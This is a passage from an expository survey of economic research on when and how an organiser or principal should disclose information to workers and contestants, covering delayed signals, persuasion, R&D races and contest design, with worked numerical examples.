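For example, if the worker arrives in the morning 75% sure that an e-mail is waiting, the principal should move that belief to either 50% or 100%, with equal chances. The principal does this by always staying silent if the inbox is empty, and staying silent one time in three if an e-mail is waiting. After silence, the worker is 50% sure that an e-mail is waiting and is just willing to start work.

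Once the belief reaches p*, it would rise above p* in the next instant if the principal gave no information. To prevent this, the principal sends, with a small probability λ·dt, a message that raises the belief to 1. If no message comes, the belief stays at p*. The delayed beep does this because each beep sounds t* after an e-mail arrives, so beeps occur at the same rate λ as e-mails.

### When a fixed delay stops being the best rule

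Ely changes the example so that the worker checks only when at least two e-mails are likely to be waiting. The best signal is still a delayed beep, now for the second e-mail, but the delay is shorter the later that e-mail arrives. With the same rate and threshold, a second e-mail at the start would cause a beep 1.68 hours later. One that arrived after an hour would cause a beep 1.15 hours after its arrival, and the delay falls towards 0.69 hours for later arrivals.

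This happens because the worker reasons much as the leader does in a hidden contest. If no second e-mail has arrived by time s, the probability that the first has arrived is λs/(1 + λs), which is also the formula for the leader's belief that the chaser has drawn level. As this probability approaches 1, the worker is almost certainly waiting for only one more e-mail, so a shorter silence is enough to bring the belief to the threshold.

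In another variant, the worker concentrates better when certain that the inbox is empty, and the principal then gains 5/4 per unit of time instead of 1. The best policy begins with messages, continues with silence and ends with delayed beeps. In the opening phase, the principal occasionally sends a vague warning, which may be a false alarm. Until it comes, the worker can concentrate fully. The warning raises the worker's belief that an email is waiting from zero to a moderate level, which reduces concentration somewhat, but the worker keeps working.

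Renault, Solan and Vieille (2014), in *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision*, independently studied a similar problem, in which an advisor wants a decision maker to choose a risky action. They define a "greedy" policy as one that maximises the advisor's payoff in the current round while revealing no more than that requires, and prove that it is optimal in many cases but not all. Ely's delayed beep is greedy, but the best policy for the worker who concentrates better is not. A greedy principal would keep that worker fully concentrated for as long as possible, using rare warnings that raise the belief straight to 50%. The best policy uses weaker but more frequent warnings, giving up some full concentration early on in return for a period of silence before any beep can end the work.

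### A listener who thinks about later messages

Ely's worker acts only on current beliefs, so the prospect of a useful message later gives the worker no reason to stay. Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020), in *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, point out that long-term commitment is therefore worth essentially nothing to the principal. A principal who could choose a new rule halfway through would choose the delayed beep again, although the worker must still be able to trust what a beep and a silence mean.

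Orlov and colleagues study a listener who looks ahead, such as a regulator deciding when to recall a drug. The manufacturer wants the regulator to wait and can run trials that reveal more about the drug. If the manufacturer can bind itself, its best policy is to promise all the results at a later date, which gives the regulator a reason to wait. But when that date comes, a manufacturer that badly wants to avoid a recall would prefer to withhold the results. The regulator foresees this and ignores the promise. The manufacturer can then only "pipet" information, releasing a little whenever the regulator is about to act. If the two sides disagree only slightly, the promise is credible, and the manufacturer does as well as if it were bound.

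A sender who wants the listener to act sooner faces a different problem. If it can't commit in advance to a plan for releasing information, it is tempted to release information that might speed up the decision. The listener anticipates this and waits, which tempts the sender to release the information even earlier. In the equilibrium that Orlov and colleagues describe, the sender reveals everything at once and can end up worse off than if it had nothing to reveal. An organiser who wants a leader to start sooner has the same aim.

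*Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024) describes how a sender can delay a decision without a long-term commitment. The listener acts only once, choosing when to stop and what to do, and the sender releases information so that the listener is always indifferent between stopping and waiting.

Suppose a juror values a correct verdict at 1, loses 0.1 for each week of the trial, and is initially 40% sure of guilt. An immediate acquittal is worth 0.60. The prosecutor can arrange the evidence so that after a week the juror is either 20% or 60% sure of guilt, with equal probability. Subtracting 0.1 for the week, stopping is then worth either 0.70 or 0.50, which still averages 0.60. After two weeks, the juror is either certain of innocence or 67% sure of guilt, and the average value of stopping is again 0.60.

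The juror never expects to gain from staying, so the prosecutor never owes the juror any information. If the prosecutor tried to release less, the juror would stop. Koh and colleagues show in companion work that this indifference between staying and stopping is exactly what a sender needs in order to do without a long-term commitment. Their method also covers a version of the e-mail example in which the worker looks ahead and wants to read an e-mail soon after it arrives.

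Patience affects the form of the messages. In *Getting the Agent to Wait*, Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh (2024) study an expert who wants to hold the attention of a listener who wants answers quickly. If both start with the same beliefs, the expert reveals information gradually when the listener is impatient, but late and abruptly when the expert is impatient. Hébert and Zhong (2026), in *Engagement Maximization*, find a policy more like Ely's. A platform keeps its users by sending rare but highly informative signals, and a user remains as uncertain as at the start until one arrives. The platform earns as much this way as it could by fully committing to a policy in advance.

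### An accelerator and a brake

In all these examples, the sender wants the listener to continue for as long as possible or act as soon as possible. A supervisor may instead want a student to persist with a doubtful project for a while and then give up. Chen and Liu (2026) model this case in *Accelerator and Brake*. Unlike their *Chasing Contests*, this model has no rival.

Neither the supervisor nor the student knows whether the project can succeed, and both become more pessimistic as time passes without a breakthrough. Only the supervisor knows whether a success would be worth a lot or a little to the student. The student decides when to abandon the project and cannot return to it afterward.

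Suppose the project has a 50% chance of being feasible, a feasible project takes an average of one year of work to yield a breakthrough, and the student and supervisor both discount the future at 10% a year. The student's alternative is worth 1, and a success is worth 4 on a good project and 1.2 on a poor one. A student who knew the project was good would give up after 3.37 years, one who thought good and poor equally likely would give up after 2.71 years, and one who knew it was poor would never begin. If the supervisor would ideally have the student give up after 3.00 years, the uninformed student stops about three and a half months too early, and the student who knows the project is good stays about four and a half months too long.

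The best policy has at most two disclosures, each at a single moment. One, the accelerator, comes before the supervisor's ideal stopping time. If the project is poor, the supervisor reveals this with some probability, so a student who hears nothing becomes more optimistic and continues. The other, the brake, comes after the ideal time. If the project is good, the supervisor reveals this with some probability, so a student who hears nothing becomes more pessimistic and stops.

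The two disclosures interfere with each other. If the accelerator makes the student very optimistic, the brake must undo more optimism. If the student expects to learn little after the ideal time, the student also has less reason to keep working before it. When the student is much less patient than the supervisor, the supervisor may have to reveal bad news gradually before the ideal time.

A student who would continue past the ideal time without any persuasion needs no accelerator. The supervisor can then achieve the best result with one disclosure at the outset and no commitment. But if the student would otherwise stop too soon, Chen and Liu find that the supervisor must commit to a binding rule, which cleverly timed messages cannot replace. They note that this differs from Koh and colleagues' result.

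### What changes in a race

An announcement rule can affect the leader even when the chaser's stopping time is held fixed. Chen and Liu call this part of the rule's effect the "beep effect" because it resembles the effect of Ely's signal. In both models, when news is announced immediately, someone who hears nothing can conclude that nothing has happened. Chen and Liu take only the name and this analogy from Ely, and do not look for the best delay.

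Delaying Ely's beep gives the principal 42 more minutes of work, because the beep ends the work. Delaying an alarm in a race is at best harmless, because the alarm prompts the leader to start working. In the running example of the two-year race, the chaser in a public contest makes a first breakthrough by 1.108 years or gives up, and an alarmed leader starts at 1.195 years. The organiser could therefore hold every alarm back until 1.195 years without changing what either contestant does, but a longer delay would leave the leader idle when it could have been working.

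In Ely's e-mail example, the principal sometimes stays silent when there is news, to keep the worker's belief from rising above the threshold. Ely's method suggests that a race organiser who wants to raise the leader's belief would instead sometimes sound an alarm when there is no news.

Suppose the organiser in the running example sends a single message, at 1.3 years. At that point, the leader starts work if it is at least 82% sure that the chaser has drawn level. The chaser, expecting the leader to idle until 1.3 years, keeps trying for a first breakthrough until 1.175 years. Of 1,000 races still running at 1.3 years, the chaser has drawn level in about 509. If the organiser sounds the alarm only in those races, about 509 leaders start work. If it also sounds the alarm in about 115 of the others, the alarm is still accurate 82% of the time, and about 624 leaders start. This works only if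 the organiser is bound to that rate of false alarms.

The leader's threshold also changes over time. Ely's p* is constant, so a constant delay can hold the worker at that threshold indefinitely. In the race, the belief needed to get the leader to start falls from certainty at 1.195 years to zero at 1.489 years. A message that would fail to get the leader to start at one date can therefore succeed a few weeks later, when less time remains.

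The largest difference between Ely's example and a race is the rival. E-mails arrive at the same rate whatever rule governs the beep, so the principal has to consider only the worker. In a race, the chaser may try for longer if the organiser keeps its progress secret, so changing the announcement rule can also change how likely the chaser is to make any progress to announce.

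## When and how often an organiser should announce progress

An organiser can announce every breakthrough immediately, announce nothing, or report on fixed dates, at random moments, or only after a period of silence. Economists have worked out good rules for several kinds of race in which everyone knows that the goal is reachable. In most of these races, the contestants start level and the organiser's main worry is that someone will give up after hearing of a rival's success. The organiser may need a different rule if the worry is that a leader will relax after hearing nothing.

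### Reports at the end of fixed cycles

Ely and colleagues let the organiser choose when the contest ends, how to divide the prize, and what to tell the contestants along the way. Each of the n identical contestants needs only one success. Working costs a contestant c per unit of time and produces successes at rate λ. The organiser sees successes but not effort, and wants as much total effort as possible for a prize worth 1.

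The contestants' combined gain is the prize minus the cost of their work. Nobody takes part at an expected loss, so their total effort is at most 1/c on average. The organiser reaches this maximum by always paying out the whole prize while leaving the contestants an expected gain of zero.

One way to do this is a contest that runs in cycles of fixed length. During a cycle, the organiser tells contestants about their own successes but not about their rivals'. If anyone has succeeded by the end of the cycle, the contest ends and everyone who has succeeded gets an equal share. Otherwise the organiser announces that nobody has succeeded, and a new cycle begins. The best cycle length T* satisfies

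(1 − e^(−nλT*)) / (n(1 − e^(−λT*))) = c/λ.

The left side is the share of the prize that a contestant who succeeds can expect, and the right side is the average cost of a success. With two contestants, λ = 1 per year and c = 0.75, the cycle lasts 0.69 years, or just over eight months. A contestant who succeeds is then equally likely to keep the whole prize or share it with the rival, so the expected share is 0.75, which equals the average cost.

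The organiser keeps the expected share at this level by staying silent during the cycle. A contestant who heard that the rival had already succeeded could hope for only half the prize, and would stop working. The cycle can't be longer, because the rival would have more time to succeed and the expected share would fall below 0.75. A shorter cycle would keep both contestants working but leave them with a surplus that the organiser could have turned into effort. A cycle of zero length is an ordinary winner-takes-all race, which ends at the first success and draws 1.00 years of work in the example, compared with 1.33 for the best cycle.

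In an earlier draft, Ely and colleagues presented the cyclical form as the optimal contest. In the published version, it is one of several designs that reach the ceiling, and "second chance" contests are the fastest of these. In a second chance contest, a set number of successes starts a countdown that gives the remaining contestants a last opportunity. The Netflix Prize, for a 10% improvement in the accuracy of a prediction algorithm, had a similar 30-day countdown after the first success.

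In the two-person example, the first success would start a countdown of 0.41 years. If the rival succeeds in that time, the rival gets 0.75 of the prize and the first contestant gets 0.25. If not, the first contestant gets the whole prize. This contest produces the same 1.33 years of work as the cyclical one, but lasts 0.83 years on average instead of 0.92.

It also makes announcements about rivals irrelevant. A success is worth 0.75 on average both before and during the countdown, so a contestant has the same reason to work whatever they know about the others. An organiser who can redesign the prize may not need to worry about what to announce. Chen and Liu's supervisor cannot do this, because the whole prize goes to whoever finishes first.

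### Silence, a rising prize and random checks

Khorasani and colleagues keep the winner-takes-all prize but let its size change over time. Two equal suppliers each need two breakthroughs, there is no deadline, and the organiser wants the project finished as soon as possible. A supplier with one breakthrough works at full effort whatever it knows about its rival. News of a rival's progress affects only a supplier with no breakthroughs, which may quit if it learns that the other is ahead.

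Such a supplier keeps working only if a first breakthrough is worth at least its average cost, c/λ. Two suppliers with one breakthrough each have equal chances of winning a prize R, and each expects to gain ½(R − c/λ). That gain is at least c/λ only if R is at least 3c/λ. An organiser who can pay that much can keep both suppliers working throughout under any announcement rule, and the project takes 5/(4λ) on average.

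The organiser does not always have to pay the full amount. If it announces all progress, it can offer 2c/λ to a supplier who wins before the rival has any breakthrough, and 3c/λ otherwise. The two cases are equally likely, so the average payment is 2.5c/λ. If it announces nothing, it can gradually raise the prize as (2 + p)c/λ, where p is each supplier's belief that the other has one breakthrough. This belief is λt/(1 + λt), the same as the leader's in a hidden contest before the chaser's stopping time. The rising prize compensates suppliers for their growing suspicion that they are behind, and also costs 2.5c/λ on average.

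The announcement rule starts to matter when the budget is below 3c/λ. Suppose λ and c are both 1 and the organiser can pay 2.5. If a supplier with no breakthrough hears that its rival has one, it quits, because catching up would gain it only 0.75 and cost 1 on average. If the organiser never announces progress, suppliers without a breakthrough work fully for a year. By then they think there is a 50% chance the rival is ahead, and they cut their effort by half.

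The next table uses the formulas that Khorasani and colleagues derive for the expected time to completion.

| When the organiser announces a first breakthrough | Expected time to completion |
|---|---|
| At once | 1.50 years |
| Never | 1.35 years |
| At the end of each one-year cycle | 1.33 years |
| After a delay of 0.80 years | 1.30 years |
| At random checks, after a year of silence | 1.28 years |

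In the last of these rules, the organiser says nothing for a year, then checks on the suppliers at random times, once a year on average, and announces any first breakthrough it finds. Until an announcement comes, each supplier's belief that its rival is ahead stays at 50%, and the supplier keeps working at full effort. With a budget of 3 instead of 2.5, the project would take 1.25 years, so the random checks make up for most of the delay caused by the smaller budget.

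The fixed delay does slightly worse here, although a delayed beep was the best rule for Ely's worker. A supplier who makes a first breakthrough gains if the rival quits. Under a fixed delay, the supplier knows the rival won't hear the news for 0.80 years, whereas under random checks the rival might hear it at any moment after the first year. The breakthrough is therefore worth more under random checks, and suppliers will keep working longer without an announcement. The organiser can also save money during that first year by raising the prize gradually from 2.0 to 2.5, without changing the suppliers' effort.

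Random checks are still not the best possible rule. In the published version of their paper, Khorasani and colleagues derive an optimal policy in which the organiser announces any change in the state of the race immediately with a probability that never falls over time. Bimpikis and colleagues also argue for silence followed by disclosure, but in contests where nobody knows at first whether the goal is achievable.

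All these rules limit bad news so that a contestant who may be behind doesn't lose hope. The chaser in a chasing contest doesn't need this protection, because it always knows the exact score. In that contest the leader receives the bad news and starts working in response.

### Showing submissions, effort or results

The best rule also depends on what the organiser has to announce. Chen, Chen and Knyazev (2022), in *Information disclosure in dynamic research contests*, study winner-takes-all contests in which contestants search privately for innovations and submit their best one. They find that when the contest has no fixed end, publishing each submission immediately is optimal among a natural set of policies. A published submission gives the others a standard to beat and might win the prize as it stands, whereas a chaser's first breakthrough cannot win anything until a second one follows.

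Publishing effort is different again, because it affects the person whose effort is published. In the model in *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018), identical contestants arrive one after another, and each chooses how much effort to make once, on arrival. A contestant's chance of winning is their share of the total effort. The organiser decides when to publish the effort so far, and each additional disclosure raises total effort.

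With three contestants, a prize of 1 and a cost of 1 per unit of effort, total effort is 0.667 if nobody sees anyone else's choice. Hinnosaar (2019), in *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures*, calculates that it rises to 0.750 if the last two see the first contestant's effort, and to 0.789 if the third also sees the second's. The contestants' combined gain falls from 0.333 to 0.211 because they spend more on the same prize.

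Contestants whose effort is visible work harder to discourage those who come later. The later contestants hold back, but by less than the extra effort that discourages them. If they held back by more, an early contestant could work harder while reducing total effort, which would increase the early contestant's share and payoff. The early contestant would keep working harder until this was no longer true.

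This depends on each contestant choosing effort only once. A visible choice that can't be revised is a commitment that later contestants have to take as given. A success doesn't commit a contestant in the same way, because its timing is partly luck. In Chen and Liu's race, both contestants decide at every moment whether to work, and neither sees the other's effort, so a leader can't deter the chaser with a visible early start.

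Hinnosaar's result also needs more than two contestants in this example. With two, total effort is 0.5 whether or not the second sees the first's choice. The first contestant's equilibrium effort is 0.25 in both cases, and raising it slightly would not change the second's best reply, so the first contestant gains nothing by trying to discourage the rival.

Announcing results can also leave total effort unchanged. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Disclosure and Temporal Refinement in Multi-Battle Team Contests*, study two teams that fight an odd number of battles, each between a different pair of players. The team that wins most of the battles wins the prize. In their three-battle example, if nobody hears the earlier results, the players in the last battle know only that it has a 50% chance of deciding the contest. If they do hear the results, they know whether it will decide the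 contest. Players exert effort in proportion to what is at stake, so average effort is the same in both cases.

The output from the spending can still differ. If each extra unit of output costs more than the last, moderate spending in every battle produces more than heavy spending in some and none in others, so the organiser should keep the results secret. If each extra unit costs less than the last, the organiser should announce the results.

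A leader in a chasing contest does not adjust its effort in proportion to its belief about the chaser, so information can change even the average amount of work. In the running example, a leader who is 51% sure that the chaser has drawn level plans to work for the last 0.60 years. A leader who knew the truth would plan to work for the last 0.80 years if the chaser had drawn level and the last 0.51 years if the chaser had given up. Given the 51% chance that the chaser has drawn level, the informed leader would plan to work for 0.66 years on average, about three weeks more than the uninformed leader. This comparison holds the chaser's behaviour fixed, but the chaser may behave differently if the organiser changes the announcement rule.

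### What carries over to a leader and a chaser

The results on Ely and colleagues' cycles, Khorasani and colleagues' random checks and Hinnosaar's published efforts all apply to equal contestants. Ely and colleagues extend their second chance contest to people who succeed at different rates, by giving smaller rewards to those who succeed more easily, but every contestant still needs one success. Chen, Gao and colleagues allow unequal abilities, but each of their players fights only one battle, so they cannot coast on an earlier success. None of these results shows which rule is best when one contestant starts one breakthrough ahead and procrastinates.

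The idea of a scheduled report carries over, in some cases without loss. We can use the starting and stopping times that Chen and Liu derive for the public contest to check when a single report has the same effect as continuous announcements.

In the running example, an alarmed leader's chance of winning against a level rival falls to δ, which is 0.40, at

T − (1/(2λ)) ln(1/(1 − 2δ)) = 1.195 years,

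and the leader waits until then however early the alarm sounds. Drawing level at that point would give a chaser the same 40% chance. The chaser needs 45% (φ) to keep trying, so it has already given up, at 1.108 years.

By 1.195 years, the chaser has therefore won, drawn level or given up, and each of these happens in about a third of races. One report at that point is enough, because the leader then either starts at once or waits until 1.489 years, exactly as it would with continuous announcements. The supervisor therefore needs only one progress meeting, a little over fourteen months into the project.

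After a report of no breakthrough, the leader idles until 1.489 years, and a chaser secretly still working could exploit this. A first breakthrough just after the report would give that chaser a 49% chance of winning, more than the 45% it needs. But a contestant cannot resume after stopping, so the chaser would have to keep working at a small loss from 1.108 years until the report. In the example, it would lose 0.0045 on average by doing so and later gain 0.0035, so it gives up as before. If φ were 0.44 and δ still 0.40, the chaser would gain overall by carrying on.

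The organiser can close this gap by also promising to announce any later breakthrough immediately. The leader would then respond at once, keeping the chaser's chance at 40% or less. The chaser would therefore have no reason to carry on, and the organiser would never have to make the second announcement. With this promise in place, the report can come earlier than 1.195 years without changing what anyone does. Since only a late report does harm, an organiser who is unsure how much the leader procrastinates should choose an early date.

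A single report is not enough when φ is at or below δ, because the chaser may still be trying when an alarmed leader would start. Suppose the prize were 3.86 and β were 0.37. Then δ would stay at 0.40, but φ would fall to 0.35. An alarmed leader would still start at 1.195 years at the earliest, but the chaser in a public contest would try until 1.398 years. In about 56 of every 1,000 races, the chaser's first breakthrough would come between these dates. With continuous announcements, the leader would start work as soon as it heard of the breakthrough, but a single report at 1.195 years would miss them all. The organiser could still stay silent until 1.195 years, but would then have to announce any breakthrough immediately.

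If the leader procrastinates less, even the initial silence can delay the leader's effort. With the original prize and β at 0.6, δ is 0.70. The chaser tries until 0.849 years, and a leader who hears nothing starts at about 0.63 years, earlier than a lone leader (0.796 years) because the chaser might still draw level. An alarm at any time before that makes the leader start at once. With quarterly reports, the news would reach the leader about six weeks late on average.

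## How a leader who does not procrastinate reads a rival's breakthrough

In Chen and Liu's race, a leader with no present bias starts at once, so an alarm cannot make them start earlier. But that leader can only work or idle, and knows that the project can be finished. A real student can also vary how hard they work, and may doubt that the project will succeed. An alarm then matters because the student learns that they have lost the lead, and may also learn that the project is more promising than it looked.

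### Why close races draw the most effort

A best-of-three contest shows how a lead affects effort. After the first battle, the leader needs one more win and the chaser needs two, as in a chasing contest. In *Fighting for Lemons*, Beccuti and Möller (2020) solve a version in which each contestant's chance of winning a battle equals their share of the total effort. Suppose everyone knows that the prize is worth 1.

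If the chaser wins the second battle, the two are level, and each puts 0.25 into the third. Each then has an even chance of the prize, so reaching the third battle is worth 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. The leader gets 1 by winning the second battle and 0.25 by losing it, so winning is worth 0.75 to the leader. It is worth 0.25 to the chaser, who gets nothing by losing. The leader puts in 0.14 and the chaser 0.05, and the leader wins the second battle three times in four. If the chaser draws level, the leader's effort rises from 0.14 to 0.25.

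Economists call the chaser's weak response the discouragement effect. Winning the second battle earns the chaser only the right to another expensive fight.

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, find the same pattern in a longer race where only the gap between the contestants matters. The leader works harder than the contestant behind, and both work harder as the gap narrows. The result also holds, under certain conditions, when each contestant has a separate distance to the finish. Kassab and Xie (2025) observe the same ranking in a laboratory patent race, where tied players make the most effort and those behind make the least.

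Rasmusen (1989) explains in *A Theory of Rivalry* that when two contestants are level, effort can both win a lead and prevent falling behind. A leader's effort can only protect the lead and a chaser's can only help it catch up, so each has less at stake than when they are level. The leader still tries harder than the chaser, because keeping the lead also avoids the harder contest that would follow a tie. In the last period there is no later contest to avoid, so the two try equally hard.

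A large enough lead can effectively decide a contest before it ends. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026), a later paper related to *Racing with Uncertainty*, analyses a tug-of-war that a contestant wins by getting a set number of victories ahead. Each victory increases the winner's incentive to win the next battle relative to the loser's. Once the loser is far enough behind, it gives up, and the leader wins the remaining battles with little effort.

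One exception is work by Hörner (2004), cited by Bimpikis and colleagues, in which firms invest most when they are far ahead, to make the lead last, or when they are so far behind that the rival might escape.

### What the leader does on learning the score

Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, study the race closest to Chen and Liu's. Two firms each need two breakthroughs, and both always know how many each has made. There is no deadline or present bias, and each firm chooses how fast to work. Working at rate p, the chance of a breakthrough per unit of time, costs c(p), and each increase in speed costs more than the one before.

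A firm with one breakthrough chooses the speed at which

c′(p) = W − V,

where c′(p) is the cost of going slightly faster, W is the prize and V is the firm's continuation payoff. As for Chen and Liu's leader, finishing now adds only W − V. When the chaser draws level, V falls and this gain rises, so the leader speeds up.

For example, suppose the prize is 4, the discount rate is 10% a year, and working at rate p costs p² + 0.25 a year. Solving Grossman and Shapiro's equations gives these speeds, in breakthroughs per year.

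| Score | Leader | Chaser |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1–0 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| 1–1 | 1.42 | 1.42 |

At 0–0 and 1–1 the firms are level, so the columns refer to the two firms. When the chaser catches up, the leader's continuation payoff falls from 2.05 to 1.16, and the leader speeds up by almost half.

The chaser stays in this race because catching up is worth 1.16, while a breakthrough costs at least 1.00 on average. If the fixed part of the yearly cost rises from 0.25 to 0.40, catching up is worth only 1.10 and a breakthrough costs at least 1.26, so a firm that falls behind quits at once. The other firm, now alone, slows from 0.96 to 0.80.

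An alarm makes this leader work harder even though the leader doesn't procrastinate. But a policy of sounding alarms may not raise the leader's average effort, because the leader slows down when no alarm sounds. Suppose that for one moment the leader in the first example doesn't know the score and thinks 1–0 and 1–1 are equally likely. The leader works at 1.20, halfway between 0.97 (the effort at 1–0) and 1.42 (the effort at 1–1). Announcing the score at that moment would therefore leave average effort unchanged, as announcing results did in the three-battle team contest.

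The leader's speed-up after an alarm exactly balances its slowdown after reassurance because the formula makes the cost of extra speed rise in a straight line. If that cost rose ever more steeply, the speed-up would be smaller than the slowdown and announcing would lower the leader's average speed; if it flattened out, announcing would raise the average. These comparisons hold the chaser's behaviour fixed. A close race therefore makes the leader likely to respond to an alarm, but closeness alone is a weak reason to promise announcements in advance.

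### A leader who tries to push the chaser out

A leader can also respond by changing how it works. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) studies two contestants who see the gap between them and choose either a safe method, which makes steady progress, or a risky one, which may bring a large advance or a setback. Only the contestant in front can win at any given moment.

The contestant behind gives up if the gap becomes too large. Until then, they always use the risky method, even if it makes less progress on average than the safe one, because steady progress would never close the gap. Without a risky method, they would quit as soon as they fell even slightly behind.

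A leader never uses a risky method that is no better than the safe one on average, and always uses one that is much better. If the risky method is only moderately better, the leader switches to it only when the rival is close to quitting, because a lucky advance would then end the competition and a setback would probably still leave the leader well ahead. With a success rate of 1 per year, a discount rate of 10% and a prize worth two years' effort, a method is moderately better if its extra average progress is positive but less than about 0.36 times its volatility (the standard deviation over a year).

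The contestants in Liu's model always know the gap, so he does not compare announcement rules. But his result suggests that reassuring news need not make a leader relax. A leader who learns that the chaser is close to giving up may take more risks to push the chaser to quit. A leader who cannot see the gap would not know when to do this.

### A rival's success as evidence that the project works

Everyone in these races knows that the goal is reachable, but a doctoral student often doesn't know whether theirs is. The student's early results may be a fluke, so it is good news as well as bad when an assistant gets the same result from scratch.

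Suppose the student thinks there is a 60% chance that the early result is real. If it is, breakthroughs arrive at a rate of one per year of work; if it isn't, neither person will ever get one. The assistant works throughout. The student spends the first year teaching, then decides whether to spend the second and final year on the project. Working that year costs 1, and the prize is 4.

If the assistant has replicated the result, the student knows that it is real but has only a 43% chance of winning. If the assistant has nothing yet, the student has a 58% chance of winning if the result is real, but it is less likely to be real. In 600 of 1,000 such projects, the result is real, and the assistant has no breakthrough after a year in 221 of those. The assistant also has none in the 400 projects where the result is not real, so the chance that it is real falls from 60% to 221/621, or 36%.

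A student whose supervisor announces nothing knows only that the assistant has not won. That student puts the chance at 52%.

| What the student knows after a year | Result is real | Wins if it is real | Expected gain from working |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant has replicated it | 100% | 43% | +0.73 |
| The assistant has not replicated it | 36% | 58% | −0.17 |
| Only that the race is still on | 52% | 51% | +0.06 |

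News of the replication raises this student's expected gain from −0.17 to 0.73, because the proof that the project works adds much more to the gain than the lost lead takes away. Had the student been certain from the start that the result was real, the same news would have cut the expected gain from 1.32 to 0.73.

But announcing is still the worse policy here. With announcements, the student works only after a replication, which happens in 221 of the 1,000 races, and gives up in the 621 where the supervisor has nothing to report. With secrecy, the student works in all 842 races that are still on. Somebody finishes 510 projects with secrecy and 408 with announcements.

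The ranking reverses if the student initially thinks there is only a 40% chance that the result is real. Under secrecy, the student then expects to lose 0.33 by working, and so never works. With announcements, the student works after a replication, and the number of projects that somebody finishes rises from 238 to 272.

### When silence is bad news

Bimpikis and colleagues build their two-stage contest around this conflict. Nobody knows whether the first stage is possible, but if it is, so is the second. A rival's success in the first stage encourages a contestant by showing that it can be done (which they call the encouragement effect) and discourages the contestant by showing that the rival is ahead (the competition effect).

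With a real-time leaderboard, contestants quickly become pessimistic when no one succeeds, because each learns from two people's failures. Suppose each initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the first stage is possible and that, if it is, each contestant would succeed at a rate of one per year. After both have worked for a year without success, contestants who see the leaderboard are 12% sure that the stage is possible, while a contestant who knows only about their own failure is still 27% sure.

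Hiding progress therefore keeps contestants trying for longer, but one may quit without knowing that a rival has just shown the first stage is possible. Bimpikis and colleagues compare the two policies when they cost the same on average and the leaderboard contest's final prize is large enough to keep a contestant who is behind from quitting. The contest without announcements is more likely to produce the innovation, but the leaderboard contest produces it sooner when it succeeds, because both contestants are still working.

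A contestant who is behind needs a larger final prize to keep working than one who is ahead. If first-stage successes arrive at a rate of 2 a year and second-stage successes at 0.5, with a yearly cost of 1 and no discounting, a contestant in the second stage works for any final prize above 2. A contestant still in the first stage, facing a rival in the second, needs a prize of at least 3.

In the design Bimpikis and colleagues prefer, the organizer announces nothing until contestants with no success are about to quit, and then announces any success so far. If there has been one, the contestant who was about to quit learns that the first stage is possible and continues. If there hasn't, both stop. They prove that this design does better than a leaderboard, and better than no announcements if the second stage is very long and the first is sufficiently doubtful. It also does better than announcing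 successes after random delays at a constant rate, because with random delays each day without an announcement is slightly discouraging.

MathWorks has run programming contests that begin with a "Darkness" segment, in which nobody shares progress, followed by "Twilight" and "Daylight" segments, in which contestants can share it.

When everyone knows the goal is reachable, Bimpikis and colleagues still favour silent periods, but only to keep bad news from a contestant who has fallen behind. They conjecture that in longer contests the gaps between announcements should lengthen early on, as doubts about the goal fade, and shorten near the end, when fear of being behind matters more.

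A rival's silence can be bad news even if firms don't announce their early successes. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, study two firms that can keep a first-stage success private. Each firm still knows that its rival has not finished the second stage, which makes it less likely that the rival has finished the first. If both stages take a year on average when they are possible, a firm that starts out 50% sure they are possible will be only 21% sure after a year without success when both firms keep first-stage successes secret. It would be 12% sure if firms announced successes immediately and its rival had announced none, and 27% sure if it had no rival.

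Song and Zhao also show that when the first stage is probably possible but research is expensive, one firm working alone is more likely to finish the project than two competing firms. The competitors quit too early because they fear they are behind.

In both models, a rival's success encourages only a contestant who has not finished the first stage, because a leader who has finished it already knows that it is possible. A rival's success can encourage such a leader only if the leader's own success left some doubt, as when the student's success might have been a fluke. Bimpikis and colleagues expect silent periods to remain useful when both stages are uncertain, but do not solve that case.

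### When hiding successes helps

Halac and colleagues ask when an organiser should hide successes in a one-stage contest. In their simplest example, two people can each work in two periods on a project that may be impossible. The organiser wants both to keep working until one succeeds.

Suppose both contestants start out 50% sure that success is possible. If it is, each period of work has a 50% chance of success. The prize is 12 and a period of work costs 1. Both work in the first period. The table shows what a contestant who failed can expect to receive by working in the second period, if the rival has not publicly succeeded.

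| | Successes announced | Successes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| First to succeed takes the whole prize | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Everyone who succeeds shares it equally | 0.90 | 1.25 |

This contestant works again only if the contest both hides successes and shares the prize. When both people have publicly failed, each is only 20% sure that success is possible, and the expected reward of 0.90 is too small to justify the work. If the contest hides the rival's result, there is a one-in-six chance that the rival has succeeded. With a shared prize, the rival's success is the best case for the contestant, because it proves that success is possible and leaves half the prize available. A period's work is worth 3 in that case. If the first person to succeed takes the whole prize, work in the same case is worth nothing, so secrecy only adds a risk of working in vain.

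With two contestants, hiding successes and sharing the prize w beats the best public contest if λw/2 > c, meaning that a contestant who knew the rival had succeeded would still want to work for half the prize. With more contestants, the organiser should announce only that a critical number of them have succeeded. That number is the largest n for which λw/n is at least c, so that contestants stop once there are too many people to share with.

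Halac and colleagues also prove that an organiser who gives the whole prize to the first success should never hide successes. This does not settle whether to hide them in a chasing contest, where the chaser's first breakthrough does not win the prize. In the 60% example, the student under secrecy thinks there is a 26% chance that the assistant has replicated the result, in which case a year's work would be worth 1.73. This possibility keeps the student working, just as the chance of a shared prize does in Halac and colleagues' contest. A second stage can therefore make secrecy useful even when the winner takes the whole prize.

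### When rivals may be hiding failures

Progress reports can also be about failures. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, study firms considering the same risky investment. The first to invest takes all the revenue if the project is good. While they wait, each firm may discover that the project is bad, and the firms become more confident as time passes without bad news.

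If firms hide their failures, being first is a worrying sign, because rivals may have held back after learning something discouraging. Bobtcheff and colleagues call this a winner's curse. It makes firms wait for more evidence of their own.

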